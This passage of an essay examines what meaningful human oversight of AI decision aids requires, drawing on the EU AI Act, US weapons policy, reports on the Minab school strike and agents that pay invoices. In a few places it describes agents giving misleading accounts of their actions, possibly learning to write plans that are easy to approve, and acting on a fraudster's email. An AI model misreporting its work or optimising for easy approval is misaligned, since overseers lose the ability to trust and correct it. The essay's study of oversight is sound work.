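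Someone outside the teams would have to write the awareness questions. If the questions came from the task analysis, the half of the teams that used it would have designed their screens to answer them. The researchers should also record what the officers did, including how close they came to other vessels, and give the officers an aid that is sometimes wrong.

If the better screens raise awareness by half a standard deviation, which most researchers would call a medium effect, such an experiment would need about 63 officers for each method to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. If a rise in awareness improves performance only as much as the correlation of 0.29 suggests, performance would go up by about 0.15 standard deviations, and the experiment would need about 750 officers for each method to have the same chance of detecting that improvement.

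They could reduce these numbers by having every officer use both kinds of screen, in different encounters and in a varied order. They could also choose encounters where the right decision depends on a single fact. If the recommended course leads towards the fishing boat, for example, an officer who knows about the boat will hardly ever follow it, so a difference in awareness should directly affect where the ship goes.

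## What does meaningful human control require of the operator's awareness?

Many laws and military policies rely on a person to stop a machine's mistakes. In debates about autonomous weapons, people usually call this aim "meaningful human control". A ship's officer can always refuse a turn that a decision aid recommends, but has a reason to refuse only if they know about the fishing boat in its path. Giving someone the final decision therefore achieves little unless they know enough to make it.

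### What the rules ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or grades students. The companies that develop these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or override it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

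These duties do not apply yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July moved it to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in products such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. According to a summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems in the first group that are already on the market by December 2027 will have to comply only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

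*Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amending regulation, lists 11 changes, none of them to Article 14. But one affects the competence of overseers. Organisations used to have to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy", and now they only have to take measures to support it. An employer could presumably comply by running a course, even if the staff still can't recognise a bad recommendation.

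EU law regulates ships' equipment separately, so Article 14 would probably not bind the maker of the collision-avoidance aid. The ship still shows what each duty would require an operator to know:

| What Article 14 asks for | What the officer would need to know when the advice appears |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits | The aid is working without radar |
| Notice anomalies | The tanker's track stopped updating three minutes ago |
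| Stay aware of automation bias | Which of the facts behind the advice the officer has checked elsewhere |
| Interpret the output | The 1.1 miles is an estimate that assumes the tanker holds its course |
| Disregard or override it | Another safe course exists, and there are 12 minutes to take it |
| Stop the system | What the officer will have to do by hand afterwards |

Automation bias is the hardest of these to translate into an awareness requirement. An officer may know that people rely too much on machines without knowing which recommendation is wrong. It is much more useful to know that nobody has compared a particular recommendation with the radar, because the officer then knows what to do next.

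The Act requires only that systems make it possible for overseers to have this knowledge, not that overseers actually have it. A provider could put all six facts on the screen, and the officer could still miss them. Someone would have to test officers' awareness while they used the system to find out whether they had noticed the facts.

American policy on weapons is less specific. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in its present form in January 2023, requires weapon systems to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, adds in its summary that people who authorise or operate these weapons must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. The policy leaves open how much judgement is appropriate,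 but to judge a strike, a commander would have to know at least what is at the target now, who else is nearby, and how old the information is.

Its allies' policies are similarly open-ended. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

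The American directive applies only to weapon systems, so software that merely recommends targets seems to fall outside it, even if a commander fires a missile on its advice. The EU's Act excludes systems used only for military purposes.

### Five conditions for control

To control a decision, an operator needs relevant information, time to use it, the competence to judge it, the authority to refuse, and some evidence that does not come from the aid. Any one of these can be missing even when the other four are present.

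Meaningful human control requires the operator to have information about the case at hand, time to consider it, and the competence to interpret it. A doctor may know that the diagnostic software is right 96 percent of the time but not that this patient's drain is filling with blood. A doctor who knows about the blood but has only ten seconds before the next patient may not take it into account. A student with plenty of time might look at the same drain and not realise what it means. Competence can also fade, as Bainbridge warned, if the software makes the diagnoses and the doctor only approves them.

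Operators need more than a "reject" button to have authority over an automated aid's output. If a hospital requires doctors to give written reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting one, they will find it easier to accept. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, recommend choosing reviewers who do not benefit from approving an output and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny.

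Independent evidence is the easiest condition to overlook, because checking the same data twice feels like verification. Suppose three reviewers each notice 80 percent of errors. If they use separate sources and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss an error less than 1 percent of the time. If they all rely on the same faulty record the aid used, they may all miss the errors it caused. The AI Act generally requires two people to separately verify a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. This helps when one of them is careless, but it helps less when both are comparing the same blurred photograph.

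Baum and Laux make a related distinction between overseers who form their own judgement and those whose judgement depends partly on how the system represents the case. An officer who looks only at the aid's chart is in the second group, however carefully they study it.

### How much time each decision gets

Checking against a separate source takes longer than reading the aid's own summary, so the number of recommendations limits how many an operator can check properly. The average time available for each is the time set aside for reviewing divided by the number that arrive. Suppose an operator can spend 30 minutes of every hour on reviewing, and a proper check takes five minutes:

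| Recommendations per hour | Time for each | Share the operator can check properly |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes | 100% |
| 30 | 1 minute | 20% |
| 120 | 15 seconds | 5% |

At 120 recommendations an hour, the operator can either glance at all of them or check six and approve the other 114 unread. If nothing distinguishes the wrong recommendations in advance, the second approach will let 95 percent of them through unchecked. A display that picks out the doubtful cases can improve on this, provided it does not miss the same errors as the aid.

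The average also makes the workload look easier than it is, because work rarely arrives evenly. An operator can comfortably handle six recommendations an hour if they come ten minutes apart, but not if all six arrive as the ship enters a strait.

### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two cruise missiles hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to the United States and reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. A separate UN communication in July cited information that at least 168 people had died.

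The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that a wall appeared between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2026, the school had its own website.

American planners were using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and strike planning in one program. Its role is known only from press reports, most of them based on unnamed sources. People involved in the military's internal review told Bloomberg, whose account EconoTimes summarises, that military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility and that Maven then included it among the sites it recommended for the first day. They also said that some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, had trusted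 Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts.

Other reports broadly agree. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times article about an analyst who had noticed changes at the site years before. According to the article, investigators identified two central failures: someone missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless someone compared old satellite images with new ones. Newsweek wrote in November that officials blamed over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and ignored warnings.

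Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to a September report by Outlook India. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. Members of Congress demanded the inquiry's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not published them by 26 November.

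If these accounts are right, the people who approved the strike had the authority to refuse it but lacked up-to-date information. They also seem to have had no independent evidence, since the record that caused Maven's error would have reassured a reviewer who looked it up. The accounts point to old records, a lost warning, missing specialists and overconfidence, but give no grounds for blaming the design of Maven's interface.

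Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI may amplify existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement, and that asking whether an AI mistook a school for a military target is too narrow. Speed is one of those conditions, and Bloomberg reported that Maven had reduced work on proposed target lists from hours to minutes.

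*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, published by the Arms Control Association, quotes the White House as saying that American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war. A single reviewer working around the clock would have had about four minutes for each target. The Decoder reports that Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, which would have left that reviewer about 86 seconds for each.

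Neither figure estimates how long anyone spent on the school, because many people would have worked at once and planners could have prepared targets before the war. The calculation is more useful for estimating how many reviewers such a campaign needs. If comparing a site with recent images and other records takes 30 minutes, checking 1,000 targets takes 500 hours, or a day's work for 63 people on eight-hour shifts.

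An error can also enter before anyone recommends an action. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a false intelligence report that circulated across the American military in the spring of 2026. AI had contributed to the report, which said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

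Officers planning an interception would be reading an intelligence report and might not think of themselves as overseeing an AI. To judge the report, they would need to know what evidence the claim was based on and whether a person had checked it. A rule requiring human judgement over the final use of force does not give them that information.

### Agents that act for their users

AI agents built on language models can carry out long tasks and choose most of the steps themselves. Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay a company's overdue invoices. The agent reads the company's email, matches invoices to orders, updates suppliers' bank details and schedules the payments, asking the clerk for approval 40 times. The 23rd request is to use new bank details from an email that a fraudster sent. The clerk has already approved 22 harmless requests and approves this one too.

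Mitchell and colleagues argue that people in the clerk's position have an almost impossible job, because they have to get the invoices paid and oversee the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can read them, and its account of what it did may be misleading. Even experienced software developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan says. People who approve one request after another develop what Mitchell and colleagues call "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention.

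Their main claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". As the agent does more of the work, the clerk gets less practice and finds it harder to recognise a suspicious invoice. They add that developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of the agent. If tired clerks approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent could learn to write plans that are easy to approve.

The first part of this argument is plausible and extends Bainbridge's point about fading skills. However, much of the evidence Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from people using AI to do work, such as writing essays, which differs from supervising an agent for months. They raise the training loop as a possibility but don't show that it has happened.

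Agents also create new ways for an operator's awareness to go out of date, and Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe three in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*. The agent may change its plan while carrying it out. It may give a fluent explanation with little evidence behind it, for example, of why the new bank details can be trusted. An update to its model, instructions or memory may also make it treat an identical invoice differently next month.

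Human teams usually correct misunderstandings by talking as they work. Lou and colleagues doubt that this will always work with agents, and warn that people can lose oversight of an agent even when they share awareness with it. The clerk and the agent might agree at nine o'clock on what the agent will do, but by ten it might be doing something else. Or the clerk might know exactly what the agent is doing and have no practical way to stop it in time. Their article is a commentary that poses research questions, so how often this happens remains unknown.

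The clerk needs only to notice the few of the 40 steps that move money or change who receives it, and to see the evidence for them. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) takes this approach with AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether monitoring software can find consequential choices that an agent did not bring to the user's attention, along with the evidence for checking them. Such software might show the clerk one line, "New bank details, taken from an email received yesterday", and a link to the email. The clerk would then depend on the monitor, which is itself a decision aid and can miss things.

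Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the job. The software could group related actions so that the clerk reviews them together, or ask for the clerk's opinion before showing the agent's. Asking for the clerk's opinion first needs testing in each setting, since it did not help overall in the heart-sound experiment. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate staff, and have people regularly do the work without AI.

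Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in the agent's output to see whether the reviewer catches them. If a clerk catches 14 of 20 planted errors, the best estimate is that they catch about 70 percent of errors of that kind, though with such a small sample the true figure could easily be 50 or 90. This would give an employer direct evidence about oversight, which a record of approvals cannot. But it is also workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge, and managers could use the results to judge staff rather than to improve the job.

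### Eight tutors and a chatbot

According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on human oversight is either theoretical or based on short tests with artificial tasks. An exception is *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, in which Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of the resulting conversations a week and say what the assistant should have done differently.

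The students had 2,493 interactions with the assistant, far more than the tutors could have followed live. Reviewing them afterwards let the tutors choose a sample. At five conversations a week each, eight tutors would read 480 in twelve weeks, or about a fifth of the total if each interaction counts as one conversation. But a tutor sees a bad answer only after the student has read it.

After about two months, Faas and colleagues made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with other tutors, send messages to students and receive comments on their feedback. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier feedback to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly so that it would explain less and give away less in its hints.

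The filter helped tutors, who had found the work repetitive and liked being able to look for the conversations most worth reading. Sharing gave them a sense of community. Seven of the eight tutors reported a greater sense of mastery in the last questionnaire than in the one before, and the eighth reported no change. Mastery here covers how well they understood the AI and their own role. The sample was tiny and there was no comparison group, so practice or the end of term may explain part of the increase.

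The tutors still did not know whether their feedback made any difference, because the researchers had applied it only once. A better screen could have shown the effects of their feedback more clearly, but only if there had been more of them. The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave. One said they had seen a problem in one chat and then "the opposite" in another. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can display a standard and help people discuss it, but that someone responsible for the course has to decide what the standard is.

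Besides competence, operators need a clear standard for when to object. Tutors who knew statistics well still could not say whether a hint gave too much away, because nobody had decided how much was too much. A tutor might understand the whole conversation, foresee its effect on the student, and still be unsure whether to object.

Some tutors valued the work because they learned from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues are wary of encouraging this, because tutors who learn from the assistant what a good explanation looks like become less able to judge its explanations independently.

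The study measured what the work was like but did not test whether the tutors caught more of the assistant's mistakes after the changes, so it is weak evidence about how effective the oversight was. The results do suggest why oversight might get worse over time. People who find a task dull and doubt that it matters have little reason to keep looking closely.

### Screens or staffing?

Advocates of better interfaces have good evidence that a display can change what an operator does. For example, a side view helped air traffic controllers handle an aid's first failure. The display could also determine the outcome for the officer and the fishing boat, because the radar has already detected the boat and there are 12 minutes to act.

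Lawfare argues that the American military already has the tools to use AI responsibly but lacks the institutional commitment. The reports on Minab support this. A display can show only the information that reaches it, so somebody has to keep the records up to date, pass on an analyst's note and employ people to examine the site. Managers also decide how many recommendations each person reviews and what happens to a person who refuses one.

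Of the five conditions, a screen can help most with information, and it can also save some time. It can give access to independent evidence if the organisation collects any. Competence and authority depend mainly on training and management. The organisational view is therefore more convincing in general, but it offers little help to a well-trained officer whose screen leaves out the boat. Mitchell and colleagues similarly accept that better tools are necessary but argue that no interface can fix approval fatigue after a long session or give reviewers expertise they lack.

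### When the aid is right more often than the operator

Human intervention can also make results worse. In the first part of the heart-sound experiment, participants who had the AI's help were right less often than the AI would have been alone. Feffer's *Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Stupidity* cites a US Air Force targeting exercise with a wider gap, in which 97 percent of the AI's output was "tactically viable", compared with 48 percent for people, and the AI was over 100 times faster. That exercise compared the AI with people, so it does not show what happens when people review the AI's work.

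The effect of review depends on how often operators reject good recommendations as well as how often they catch bad ones. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 970 right and 30 wrong, and the operator rejects 20 of the wrong ones but also 50 of the right ones. That leaves 10 bad recommendations accepted and 50 good ones rejected, or 60 mistakes instead of the 30 there would have been without review. To reduce mistakes, the operator would have to reject fewer than 20 of the 970 good recommendations, or about 2 percent.

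But the mistakes may not be equally serious. If accepting bad advice does ten times as much harm as rejecting good advice, the aid alone causes 300 units of harm, and the operator reduces this to 150. In this example, the operator is worth having whenever accepting bad advice is more than two and a half times as harmful as rejecting good advice. Nobody can reverse a strike on a school, but commanders who wrongly reject a military target can often reconsider it the next day.

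What the accuracy figure measures also matters. Shabibi (2026) argues in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The article describes an attack during the 2019 raid in Syria that targeted the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two men died and a third, who said they were farm workers on their way home, lost an arm. The American military rejected his claim.

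If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the commander was wrong about who was in it. The case would count as a success in a test of how well Maven detects vehicles. At Minab too, the recommendation may have matched the records perfectly. So an operator can still be needed for a different judgement, such as whether the target is lawful, even when the aid is more accurate than people at the task its makers tested. An operator who only repeats the aid's task, more slowly and with the same data, adds much less.

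Mitchell and colleagues dispute the expectation that oversight will become unnecessary as developers train AI systems to do what people want. They argue that this training often relies on people's ratings, and that people tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers even when those answers make them less sceptical. This is a good reason to audit the ratings, but it does not show that supervision by a tired clerk will always be better than none.

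### Setting limits in advance

If nobody can judge each action in time, people can decide beforehand which actions the system may take. Faas and colleagues, following Baum and Laux, call this anticipatory oversight. The company with the invoices could forbid its agent to pay an account it has not paid before until somebody phones the supplier on a number already on file. The agent could then handle most invoices without asking, and the clerk would see only those that need a call.

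Such limits can give the operator more time for each recommendation when volume is high. At 120 recommendations an hour, the operator in the earlier example had 15 seconds for each. If agreed limits settle 19 of every 20, six an hour remain, and the operator has five minutes for each. Fatigue also doesn't affect rules, and the people who write them can consult others and take days over a decision.

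A limit still depends on information. A rule against striking schools would not have protected the school at Minab if the records listed it as a military site. A rule against striking any site that nobody had recently checked against new images would have delayed the strike until somebody did. To write the second rule, planners have to foresee that their records may be out of date. They need much the same knowledge of the system's weaknesses as an operator does, but earlier and for many cases at once.

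The people who write the limits won't foresee everything, just as no list of decisions covers an uncharted buoy. Faas and colleagues say nobody has yet studied this form of oversight empirically. They expect writing limits to be more varied than reading one conversation after another, which might make it easier to do well.

Somebody also has to handle the cases that fall outside the agent's limits, and these will tend to be unusual. A clerk who sees only six odd invoices a day may gradually forget what an ordinary one looks like. The company could have the clerk process a batch by hand each week, though this would take up some of the time that the agent saves.
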